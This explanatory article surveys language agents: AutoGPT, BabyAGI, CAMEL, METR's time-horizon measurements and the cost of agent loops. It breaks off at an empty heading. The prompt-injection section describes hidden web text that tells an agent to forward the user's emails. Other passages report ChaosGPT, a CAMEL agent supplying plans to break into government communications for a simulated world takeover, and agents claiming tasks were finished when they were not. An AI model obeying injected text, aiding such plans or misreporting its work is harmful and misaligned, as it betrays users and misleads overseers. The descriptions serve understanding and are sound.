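# Autonomous and communicative language agents: how they differ, and what is known about agents that collaborate and debate

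## What a language agent is, and two ways to build one

A language agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. The language model, the same sort of system that answers questions in a chatbot such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text. It cannot search the web or send an email by itself, but the program can do both when the model's output includes an instruction to do so.

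Language agents drew wide attention in the spring of 2023. Some developers gave a single model a goal and let it work on its own. AutoGPT is the best-known result and the standard example of an autonomous agent, which is a language agent that receives a goal and chooses its own steps without a person directing each one. Other developers had two copies of a model talk to each other until they finished a task. CAMEL works this way and is a standard example of a communicative agent, which is a language agent whose work consists largely of exchanging messages with other agents. A system can be both autonomous and communicative, as CAMEL is.

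### The loop

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a table for four near the office on Friday, at a place with good vegetarian food. The program sends this request to the model with a list of tools, which are functions the agent can call, such as web search, running code or sending mail. The model replies with a request to search the web for vegetarian restaurants near the office's postcode. The program runs the search and adds the results to the text. On the next pass, the model receives the original request, its own earlier reply and the search results, and it requests the website of the most promising restaurant. That restaurant is closed on Fridays, so the model requests the website of the second one, a step nobody had scripted. The second site has a booking form. Once the booking is confirmed, the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool request, and the program stops.

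LangChain, the maker of an open-source toolkit for building agents, breaks each pass into a thought, an action and an observation. This is the ReAct scheme (short for "reasoning and acting"), which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2022. Writing out the thought seems to help. The researcher Lilian Weng's overview of the field describes experiments in which agents that wrote a thought before each action did better than agents that only acted, both on questions that require looking things up and on decision tasks.

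The same loop fits into one line of mathematics. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give a version that, with the subscripts for individual agents left out, reads:

$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, and $\pi$ is the decision function, which in practice is the language model reading that history. The action $a_t$ is a tool call with particular settings. The environment $E$ returns an observation $o_t$, and $\oplus$ means that the program appends the action and the observation to the history. The initial history $h_0$ contains only the task. In the restaurant example, $a_0$ is the first web search, $o_0$ is the list of results, and $h_1$ is the request followed by both.

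The model does not change during a run, so anything the agent finds out has to be kept in the history. Developers measure the history's length in tokens, units of text that are each roughly three quarters of an English word. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and when the history outgrows it, the program has to cut something. Long histories are also expensive, because providers charge for input and output by the token and the model rereads all of $h_t$ at every step. If the request takes up 1,000 tokens and each step adds another 1,000, the tenth call reads about 10,000 tokens and the ten calls together read about 55,000, before any savings from caching.

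This is why nearly every account of agents covers memory. Weng treats the context window as the agent's short-term memory and a searchable outside database as its long-term memory. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division and adds modules for planning, action and the agent's "profile". The profile is usually a role prompt, the standing instruction that tells an agent who it is and how it must behave in a conversation.

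All of this lies outside the model, and it matters a good deal for how an agent behaves. Engineers call everything in an agent apart from the model the harness, and they call improving it *scaling the harness*. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) divides an agent into six interacting parts. One is the model, and the others handle memory, the assembly of the model's input, the choice of tools and sub-agents, the loop, and the checking of results. Turning off the checking, or running the loop only once, noticeably changes how the agent behaves, even with the same model.

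People have had trouble agreeing on what "agent" means. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls collecting 211 definitions on Twitter, which a language model then sorted into 13 groups. He settled on an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". OpenAI's press material of October 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), instead defines an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". Anyone can check for the mechanism Willison describes by reading the code, whereas independence is a matter of degree. OpenAI's definition would also cover systems with no loop.

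### The split of spring 2023

Developers released AutoGPT as open source on March 30, 2023, and the similar but smaller BabyAGI on April 2, according to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*. CAMEL and Generative Agents, a simulated town with 25 inhabitants, appeared in the same few weeks. LangChain's developers rebuilt parts of all four in their toolkit, then described how the projects differed in a blog post that Plushcap's *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations* (2023) dates to April 18. They classed AutoGPT and BabyAGI as "autonomous agents", and CAMEL and Generative Agents as "agent simulations".

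Their reasons came from the code. Earlier LangChain agents handled short tasks, so the program could pass the full list of past steps to the model each time. AutoGPT had open-ended goals and long runs, which made the list too long to pass in full, so it stored its steps in a database and fetched the ones that seemed relevant. BabyAGI did the same but also planned differently, drawing up a sequence of tasks, carrying out the top one and revising the list based on the result. LangChain's developers suspected that this way of planning helped with long jobs, since they had seen ordinary agents lose track of the original objective after a few steps, though they acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal.

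The LangChain team was struck that CAMEL's two agents interacted as equals. In the team's own earlier designs, one agent always called the other as a tool, as it might call a search engine. In Generative Agents, the team pointed to the simulated environment and to a long-term memory that scored events by importance and produced general conclusions from them.

LangChain's documentation defines both groups. *Autonomous Agents* describes autonomous agents as ones that run for a long time and "independently execute" towards long-term goals. *Agent Simulations* describes agent simulations as "taking multiple agents and having them interact with each other".

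This division was a reasonable description of four projects in one month, but it is a bit odd as a classification because a system can fit both categories. One category is about how long and how independently a system works, and the other is about whom it works with. Memory does not separate them either, since three of the four projects had new ways of storing and retrieving past information. LangChain's own documentation was already mixing the labels. An index of it preserved on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, lists CAMEL under agent simulations with the title "Role-Playing Autonomous Cooperative Agents".

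### Two questions behind the labels

The distinction between autonomous and communicative agents is clearer if we ask separately how much a system does without human help and with whom it exchanges messages.

| | Exchanges messages with a person | Exchanges messages with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| **A person directs each step** | An ordinary chatbot | A group of agents steered by a person, for instance a drafting agent and a reviewing agent whose user decides after every message what happens next |
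| **The system chooses its own steps** | AutoGPT | CAMEL |

The two rows are the ends of a scale. AutoGPT waits for the user to approve each step unless it is run in "continuous mode", but it still belongs in the lower row because the user can approve or stop a step but cannot change the plan. A chatbot with web search sits somewhat below the upper row because the user does not choose the search terms.

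The upper right cell was nearly empty in 2023. In *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment*, Thorsten Händler (2023) examined seven systems from that year, including AutoGPT and CAMEL, and found none that let users adjust the agents' work while it was under way. Some showed the agents' reasoning and let the user stop them. So the systems in which several agents talked to each other also happened to run without a person guiding them, which may be part of why people came to confuse communicative agents with autonomous ones.

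### One reasoning loop or several

The table's columns need a sharper criterion than "messages", because almost anything inside a program can count as a message. For example, if a model writes a draft, receives the prompt "criticise this draft" and then revises, that criterion doesn't settle whether to count one agent or two.

Kim and colleagues, a team from Google and MIT, answer that it is one. They count a system as a single agent if all perception, planning and action pass through one sequential loop controlled by one instance of a language model, however many tools it uses and however often the model reviews its own work. A multi-agent system has several such loops and some way for them to communicate.

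The line is drawn there because of the history $h_t$. In a single loop, every step can access everything that came before it, up to the limit of the context window. Separate agents have separate histories, so an agent has to compress what it knows into a message before another can use it. Kim and colleagues call this overhead a "coordination tax". In return, the agents can explore different routes at the same time.

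For the projects of 2023, the single-loop test does not always give the same answer as their developers or reviewers. Händler counts AutoGPT as three agents, one that creates tasks, one that ranks them and one that carries them out. Under the test it is probably one agent, because these parts take turns in a fixed order, and Händler himself describes the conversation in such systems as a monologue of the agent that executes the tasks. This is uncertain because a ranking prompt that contains only the task list, and none of the work done so far, already has something like a history of its own. CAMEL is a clearer case, with two agents that each answer from their own role.

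The test also makes "multi-agent" a wider term than "communicative". In the arrangement that Kim and colleagues call independent, several agents work on the same problem without reading each other's words, and a program joins their outputs at the end. In their centralised arrangement, the agents report to an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and checks or combines their results. In the decentralised one, every agent can write to every other. The hybrid one has an orchestrator but also allows some direct exchanges between the other agents.

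The number of loops in a system can be a fairly superficial detail. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes a way to convert a team of specialised agents into one agent that picks from a library of skills as needed. The converted agent came close to the team's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. But once the library grew past a certain size, the agent began to choose badly, mainly because some skills were too similar.

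### Grading autonomy part by part

The rows of the table are also hard to apply, because a system may be free in one respect and tightly scripted in another. Händler tries to address this with a taxonomy that grades autonomy at three levels. At level 0, the agents follow rules that the designers fixed in advance. At level 1, they can adapt a procedure within a framework the designers provide, and at level 2, they organise the matter themselves.

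Händler grades alignment as well as autonomy. He uses the word for how far the user can influence the system. This is narrower than its usual meaning in AI safety, which is whether a system's aims match human intentions and values. At level 0 the user only states the goal, at level 1 the user can set preferences before the run, and at level 2 the user can intervene during it. He applies both scales to 12 aspects of a system, from how it splits up a goal to how it integrates outside data. Each scale has three levels, so there are nine possible combinations per aspect and $9^{12}$, or about 282 billion, for a whole system.

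These are some of his grades for autonomy:

| Aspect graded by Händler | AutoGPT | AgentGPT | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the goal into tasks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Distributing the tasks | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rules for communication between agents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrying out actions | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Defining the agents' roles | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Using tools and data | 2 | 2 | 0 |

AgentGPT is related to AutoGPT and also uses a single executing agent. BabyAGI's grades are identical to AutoGPT's. The row of zeros is probably the most informative. CAMEL's agents can write anything to each other, but the people who wrote the program decided who speaks when and in which role. On this measure, CAMEL, the communicative system, is less autonomous than AutoGPT in two of the 12 aspects, carrying out actions and using tools and data, and more autonomous in none.

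Mixed grades can cause their own problems. Händler gives the example of a system that plans freely but has a fixed list of data sources. If its plan depends on a source not on the list, the task gets stuck.

The grades are one researcher's judgement, based on documentation, papers, code and some hands-on use. They are not entirely consistent. For carrying out actions, Händler puts CAMEL at level 2 in his text and level 1 in his table. By autonomy he also means independence from rules that designers wrote, whereas the rows of the two-by-two table are about independence from a person during the run, which is closer to his alignment scale. For example, Zapier, a service for automating office routines that he included for contrast, carries out a long chain of steps with nobody watching, but it scores almost nothing for autonomy because a person has specified each step beforehand.

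### Open environments and prompt injection

None of these classifications covers whether an agent works in an open environment, meaning one where people or systems outside the developer's control can send it input or be affected by its actions. The restaurant agent works in an open environment because it reads web pages that strangers wrote, and if it books the wrong evening, a restaurant holds an empty table.

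This is risky because the observation $o_t$ goes into the history, and the model chooses the next action from the whole history. Anyone who can write text that ends up in an observation may therefore be able to influence what the agent does. In a prompt injection, a third party deliberately places text in an agent's input, and the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a restaurant's page might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI system that reads it to forward the user's recent emails to some address. A person wouldn't see the instruction, but the model would process it like the rest of the page, and if the agent has a mail tool, its next action may be to forward the emails.

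Messages from other agents enter the history by the same route. In a group, an injected instruction that deceives one agent can therefore spread to the others in an ordinary progress report, from a sender they have no particular reason to doubt. AutoGPT is exposed from its first web search, whereas two models that only write to each other, with no web access and no outside readers, are not exposed, however autonomous they are.

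## AutoGPT, BabyAGI and AgentGPT: one agent working towards a goal

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small video-game company, released AutoGPT about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It soon topped the list of trending projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and people tried using it to do market research, outline podcasts and write whole programs. They also found that it often got stuck repeating itself, which cost them money.

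Today's agents are far more capable than AutoGPT and its two best-known relatives, BabyAGI and AgentGPT, but these older agents are still a good place to start. Their code was simple enough to follow step by step, and most of the problems of agents working alone appeared in them early.

### One step of AutoGPT

To start AutoGPT, the user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The program then repeatedly sends the model a prompt containing the goals, the available commands, recent history and some older notes from memory. The model must reply in a fixed format, with separate fields for thoughts, reasoning, a plan, criticism of that plan and a command for the program to run.

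Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, printed several of these replies from an agent shopping in a copy of an online store. In one of them, the user had asked for a two-pack of pink hair towels from the brand Niuta for less than $20, and the agent had just received a page of search results. GPT-4 filled in the fields roughly like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Thoughts | There is a matching item for less than $20 |
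| Reasoning | The first item fits the description and costs $4.99 |
| Plan | Click on the item, review its details, buy it |
| Criticism | Going back to the search is unnecessary, since the item is already there |
| Command | Click, with the product's number |

The criticism refers to a hint in the prompt to go back to the search page. The researchers were testing whether such suggestions from another model help.

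The program then carries out the command, here by opening the product's page, and adds the page's text to the history as the result. It also saves a record of the step in a database outside the model. AutoGPT converts each record into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Before the next step, it finds the records whose embeddings are closest to that of the latest messages and copies them into the prompt. A note about the towels' price can therefore return to the prompt twenty steps later, but only if the latest messages are similar enough to it.

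### BabyAGI's three prompts

BabyAGI, by the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, is a much shorter program. It keeps a list of tasks and calls the model three times per cycle. Suppose a version with web access has to book Friday's dinner, and its top task is to check the opening hours of the most promising restaurant.

1. The execution prompt contains the objective, the task and a few related entries from memory. The model's answer is that the restaurant closes on Fridays, and the program stores this result.
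2. The task-creation prompt contains the objective, the new result and the tasks that are still open. The model adds a task, to find another restaurant that opens on Fridays.
3. The prioritisation prompt contains the objective and the list of tasks. The model returns the list in a new order, and the program starts again with whatever is now at the top.

The third prompt doesn't include the result of the first call. If the second call doesn't produce a sensible new task, the third may well move "book a table at the first restaurant" to the top, even though the program has already stored that the restaurant is closed.

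AgentGPT, from the start-up Reworkd, put a similar loop on a website. Users typed in a name for the agent and a goal, then watched the tasks appear. This mainly widened the audience, because AutoGPT needed a programming environment and a paid OpenAI account, which ruled out most people who had read about it.

BabyAGI is hard to classify as one agent or several because it uses three prompts, which programmers often call the execution agent, the task-creation agent and the prioritisation agent. Under the single-loop test, though, it looks like one agent, because the prompts run in a fixed order on the same model.

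It is probably best to treat BabyAGI as one agent that reads its own notes selectively. The strongest reason to doubt this is that the prioritisation prompt leaves out how the work has gone. But nothing in that prompt accumulates between cycles, and everything that lasts is in the task list and the memory, which belong to the whole program. BabyAGI still has one of the drawbacks of dividing up work, since one prompt can lack information produced by another, and it does no work in parallel to make up for this.

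### Tests in a shop and a household

Yang and colleagues define an "Auto-GPT styled agent" by five properties:

- It receives high-level goals and instructions at the start, and no step-by-step guidance from people after that.
- It produces a monologue of thoughts, reasoning, plan and criticism for every action.
- It can use various tools after simple instructions and a few examples.
- It has a long-term memory and a way of retrieving things from it.
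- Adapting it to a new kind of task takes little more than stating the goal and describing the tools.

They then tried such agents on two existing benchmarks. WebShop is an imitation online store with about 1.18 million products from Amazon. The agent receives an instruction like the one about the towels and succeeds only if it buys the right product with the right attributes and options at an acceptable price. Yang and colleagues used the first 50 instructions, since running GPT-4 on more would have cost too much. ALFWorld is a text-based household game with tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop, and they tested the agents on 134 games.

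For comparison, they ran an imitation-learning model, a smaller model that its developers had trained on demonstrations of the task, on each benchmark. They also tested a version of AutoGPT in which the program added the trained model's suggested action to the prompt at each step and asked the language model to treat it as a reference and make its own judgement.

| Success rate | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with one suggestion | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with one suggestion |
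|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained baseline | 22.7% | – | 30.6% | – |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24.0% | 30.0% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14.0% | 24.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 20.0% | 7.5% | 3.0% |

On WebShop, GPT-4 essentially tied with the baseline, getting 12 of the 50 purchases right to the baseline's 11 or so, and Yang and colleagues ran AutoGPT without suggestions only once. The ALFWorld result is much stronger. GPT-4 succeeded in 65 games and the baseline in 41, even though the baseline had 50 steps per game and AutoGPT only 35. Performance also varied strikingly between models, even though the program around them stayed the same. Vicuna, a small open model, scored zero on both benchmarks. On WebShop, at least, this was because it could not write its replies in the required format, so the program had no command to run.

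GPT-4 was also more selective than the baseline, which always bought something. GPT-4 made a purchase in 68% of cases and got 35% of those purchases right. Yang and colleagues reasonably point out that a real shopper may prefer no purchase to a wrong one, but an assistant that gets about two in three purchases wrong is still too unreliable to trust with someone's money.

The second opinions raised GPT-4's success on WebShop to 30%, and to 32% when the program showed five suggestions instead of one, a gain of only three or four purchases out of 50. The improvement is a bit surprising because GPT-4 alone was at least as good as the model advising it. Yang and colleagues suspect that outside suggestions offset biases in GPT-4's decisions, but they describe the mechanism as elusive. A simpler explanation for part of the gain may be that the trained model's suggestions drew on product images,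 which GPT-4 could not use.

Bad advice hurt GPT-3.5 on WebShop, where random suggestions from the researchers lowered its success rate to 6%, the same as for a rule that always buys the first search result. In ALFWorld, the trained model's suggestions were often repetitive or irrelevant. GPT-4 disagreed with 85% of them and solved four more games, whereas GPT-3.5 got stuck in the repetition and solved only four games, down from ten.

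AutoGPT is still not a communicative agent, because the adviser is a specialised model that never receives a reply, and its advice is just more text in AutoGPT's prompt. But the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also matters for groups of agents, because an agent that can't tell good advice from bad may do better without any.

### Loops, lost work and false facts

AutoGPT's best-known fault was repeating itself. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed its finite context window for its tendency to "go off the rails". For example, the agent may try to open a broken web page, and some steps later the record of that attempt drops out of the prompt. If the memory search doesn't retrieve it, the model is likely to request the same page again, because the prompt looks much as it did before the attempt. The agent can also lose the record of finished work and repeat it, so the user pays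 for it twice.

Agents other than language models also get stuck in loops. In logs printed by Yang and colleagues, the trained ALFWorld baseline was supposed to put a pepper shaker in a drawer. It went to the same cabinet more than ten times in a row, put a salt shaker in the drawer instead, and then got stuck at another cabinet.

A less visible fault is that the agent treats its earlier mistakes as facts. In another of the WebShop examples, the user wanted a folding storage box in faux leather, 60 by 40 by 40 centimetres, for less than $160. GPT-4 followed a suggestion and chose a product whose truncated title gave a size beginning "40x40x". In its reasoning field, it wrote that the item met the requirements for size, material and price, and in its criticism field it wrote only "N/A". A faux-leather storage bench of exactly the right size was listed further down the same page for $100.

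This may still have turned out all right, because the product's own page could have offered a larger version. But GPT-4 had not seen that page yet, and its statement that the size matched went into the history next to the real search results. At later steps, the model reads both, and nothing marks the statement as a guess. In an ordinary chat, the user could object before the next step. The journalist Avram Piltch made a related complaint in April 2023, writing that AutoGPT "might be too autonomous to be useful", since it didn't ask the user to clarify requests or let the user correct its course.

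Agents also misjudged whether they had finished. AutoGPT with Claude treated 79% of the ALFWorld games as finished, but it had solved only 8%.

### Twenty steps at 95%

Even a fairly reliable agent runs into trouble on a long task. Suppose it gets each step right 95% of the time, the task takes 20 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is

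$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes the same difficulty in real agents, which often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the single steps.

The assumption that steps fail independently is usually false in practice. Some tasks are too hard for an agent, so its failures are concentrated in those tasks. In the extreme case, an agent could complete 95% of tasks without error and fail at every step of the rest. It would still get 95% of its steps right, but it would finish 95% of its tasks rather than 36%.

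The assumption that every mistake is fatal is also too strict, since an agent that sees an error message can try something else. If it catches and repairs half of its mistakes, the effective reliability per step is 97.5% and the chance of success rises to about 60%. But reliability may fall during a run as old errors fill up the history. The 36% figure is therefore more useful as a warning about long tasks than as a forecast for any particular agent.

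Cost grows with the number of steps too. In 2023, the cheapest version of GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. Its context window held about 8,000 tokens, so a typical AutoGPT step might use 6,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. Fifty such steps cost

$$50 \times (6 \times \$0.03 + 0.5 \times \$0.06) = \$9.00 + \$1.50 = \$10.50.$$

Most of the money is spent on rereading the goals, commands and history. The 20-step task from the previous example would cost $4.20 per attempt. If only 36% of attempts succeed, each success costs about $11.70 on average, not counting the work of checking which attempts succeeded.

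### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, a user set up AutoGPT under the name ChaosGPT and gave it five goals: wipe out humanity, dominate the world, cause mayhem, manipulate people on a mass scale and live forever. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted disparaging remarks about humankind on Twitter. Newspapers and television stations covered it widely.

The user typed these goals into the same fields that other people used for market research, so the episode is very little evidence about whether an agent might pursue such goals by itself. It does show that AutoGPT would start work on any goal a user entered, and that the result was harmless mainly because the agent could do so little. The break-ins by autonomous agents that made news in 2026 began in security tests, and nobody had set a goal of this kind.

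### Time horizons in 2025 and 2026

METR has the best-known measure of how far autonomous agents have come since then. It pairs a model with tools and a program that runs the loop, just as AutoGPT did, and gives the agent a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the same task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as its length. The agent gets six attempts at each task, and an automatic check decides whether it has succeeded. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

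$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log_2 t)}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the agent's predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from the fit, and $b$ expresses how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through one half, so $t_{50} = 2^{a/b}$.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent also does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 95% example leaves out this concentration of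 failures in particular tasks.

METR (2026) revised the estimates in January with a larger set of tasks and put GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

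The likely reason is that METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of the curve's 50% success point to locate it, including tasks the agent mostly fails. An agent that solves nearly everything leaves only a handful of very long tasks to fix that point, so a single faulty task or lucky run can move the estimate a long way. People are also less likely to finish very long tasks, which makes the human times less reliable for the tasks that matter most to the estimate.

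METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents new evaluations of public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both accounts are second-hand, but the numbers are at least plausible, since going from 214 minutes in August 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026 takes about three and a half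 doublings in 13 months, or one every 3.7 months.

Two statistical re-analyses from autumn 2026 suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single value. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

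Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard to achieve. Difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress on METR's chart may therefore look more impressive than it was.

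A bigger doubt is how much of this carries over to ordinary work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, and compares the agents with people who are new to the project. The models did worse on tasks in the November update that call for judgement. They scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but that bar may be lower than what the staff would consider useful.

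Internal figures from AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are large gains for seven months, but an agent with a time horizon of a working week should do far better on a four-hour task. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs, and in 25% when they wrote code for the systems that serve models to users.

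The sharpest criticism of the chart comes from the writer Ramez Naam. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours for the same success rate. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows a project can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so the same job counts as a shorter task. But four hours is 15 times as long as 16 minutes, and Naam finds even larger gaps when he extrapolates METR's trend to newer models.

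He seems right that nobody should read the chart as a forecast of what an agent will do in an office, and METR warns against that on its own page. But that doesn't mean the agents are of little use. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October 2026, enough to pay for more than 200 of the 50-step AutoGPT runs above.

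## CAMEL: two agents that instruct and answer each other

In an ordinary chat with a language model, a person decides what to ask next, notices when an answer misses the point and stops when they have what they need. AutoGPT removes that person and leaves one model to plan alone. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the person's role to a second agent, so that one agent asks and the other answers.

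Li and colleagues had in mind people who want something they don't know how to ask for. Someone who knows nothing about trading, for instance, would struggle to guide a chatbot through building a trading program. The paper describes its aim as "autonomous cooperation among communicative agents", which applies both labels from spring 2023 to the same system. The labels are compatible here because the agents communicate with each other so that no person has to guide them.

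### Building a trading bot

In the paper's main example, a person supplies an idea, "develop a trading bot for the stock market", and two roles, a stock trader and a Python programmer. A separate call to the model, the task specifier, then turns the idea into a more specific task, in this case building a bot that watches social media for positive or negative comments about a stock and trades on the results. The prompt includes an instruction to be creative, so the model invents details the person may not have wanted.

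The program then gives each agent a role prompt that stays the same throughout the session. The trader is the "AI user" and must give one instruction at a time, with any input the programmer needs. The programmer is the "AI assistant" and must begin each answer with "Solution:" and end it with "Next request". Li and colleagues call this inception prompting, because people write prompts only at the start and the agents prompt each other after that.

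The trader first asked the programmer to install the necessary Python libraries, and the programmer listed five, with the commands to install each. The trader then had the programmer import the libraries, set up access to Twitter and write a function that rates a tweet as positive, neutral or negative. The trader's fourteenth instruction was to combine everything into a program that checks the tweets every minute and trades accordingly. After the programmer answered, the trader ended the session by sending a fixed end-of-task word.

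The finished bot would not have worked because its code defines two functions named `execute_trade`. One takes three inputs and decides whether to buy or sell, and the other takes seven and places the order. Python keeps only the later definition, the one with seven inputs, so the program would crash when its main loop tried to make its first trading decision. Neither agent could run code, and the trader declared the task done without any test.

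### The conversation as a formula

Li and colleagues write the conversation up to step $t$ as a set of pairs, each consisting of an instruction $I$ and the solution $S$ that answers it:

$$M_t = \{(I_0, S_0), \ldots, (I_t, S_t)\}$$

In the example, $I_0$ is the request to install the libraries and $S_0$ is the list of five. The next step then has three parts:

$$I_{t+1} = U(M_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1}), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(I_{t+1}, S_{t+1})\}$$

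The user agent $U$ reads the whole conversation and writes a new instruction. The assistant agent $A$ reads the same conversation plus that instruction and writes a solution. The program then adds the instruction and solution to the conversation. In the experiments, $U$ and $A$ were both GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, and differed only in their role prompts.

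This exchange is much like a single agent's loop, with the instruction in place of the action and the solution in place of the observation. But an agent that uses tools gets its observations from outside the model, and a web page or an error message can contradict what the model expected. In CAMEL, the reply comes from another copy of the same model, which is likely to make the same mistakes. The two agents do all their work in the conversation, so they don't have to compress it into messages for each other, as teammates usually do.

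### Four failures and the rules against them

To study many such conversations, Li and colleagues had the model generate 50 assistant roles, 50 user roles and 10 tasks for each pair of roles. The resulting dataset, AI Society, contains 25,000 conversations. They found four recurring failures.

| Failure | What happens | Line in the role prompts | Rule that ends the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role flipping | The assistant starts giving the user instructions | "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" | The assistant gives an instruction |
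| Repeated instructions | The assistant repeats the request and does not answer it | Answers must start with "Solution:" and be specific | None specific to this failure |
| Empty promises | The assistant writes "I will…" and nothing follows | The same line, with a request for examples and implementations | None specific to this failure |
| Endless thanks and goodbyes | The agents stay polite and make no progress | The user must send the end-of-task word once the task is done | The end-of-task word, or three rounds without an instruction |

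Li and colleagues wrote the "Solution:" line to prevent empty promises, and its wording should discourage repetition too. The program also stops every conversation when either agent reaches the model's token limit or after 40 messages, whichever comes first. These limits are useful because the agents could not always get out of a loop themselves. In some conversations, they wrote that they were stuck, then carried on.

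The prompt lines only partly worked. In AI Society, conversations most often ended because the assistant had started giving instructions, which two sentences in its prompt forbade. Li and colleagues tried two changes, removing the fixed answer format and adding a planner that split the task into subtasks beforehand. Each change reduced role flipping and led more conversations to end with the end-of-task word, but also led to many more empty promises. Ending every answer with "Next request" may have made the assistant more likely to give orders, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the planner reduced role flipping without removing that phrase.

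Another line required the assistant to decline instructions it could not carry out for moral or legal reasons. But in one conversation, an assistant playing a hacker helped a user playing an artificial general intelligence to take over the world. The assistant supplied plans for breaking into governments' communication systems. The user later asked how to keep its rule ethical and transparent, and the conversation ended only when it reached the token limit.

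### The price of a long conversation

The cap of 40 messages was partly about money. Like a single agent, each of the two rereads the whole history before it writes. Suppose each message has 200 tokens. The first agent to write has no messages to read, the second message requires reading one, and the fortieth requires reading 39. Leaving out the role prompts, the agents read

$$200 \times (0 + 1 + 2 + \cdots + 39) = 200 \times \frac{40 \times 39}{2} = 156{,}000$$

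tokens in total, although they write only 8,000. With 80 messages, they would write twice as much but read 632,000 tokens, about four times as much. In general, $n$ messages of $m$ tokens require reading $m \, n(n-1)/2$ tokens, which grows roughly with the square of $n$.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's context window held only about 4,000 tokens at the time, so about 20 messages of this length would have filled it. In a second dataset, Code, where the answers contained long stretches of program text, most conversations ended at the token limit. Few conversations in either dataset reached 40 messages. Li and colleagues kept the 40-message cap as a safeguard because they feared that a chat that failed to stop could make thousands of calls and cost hundreds of dollars.

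### Was the conversation better than a single answer?

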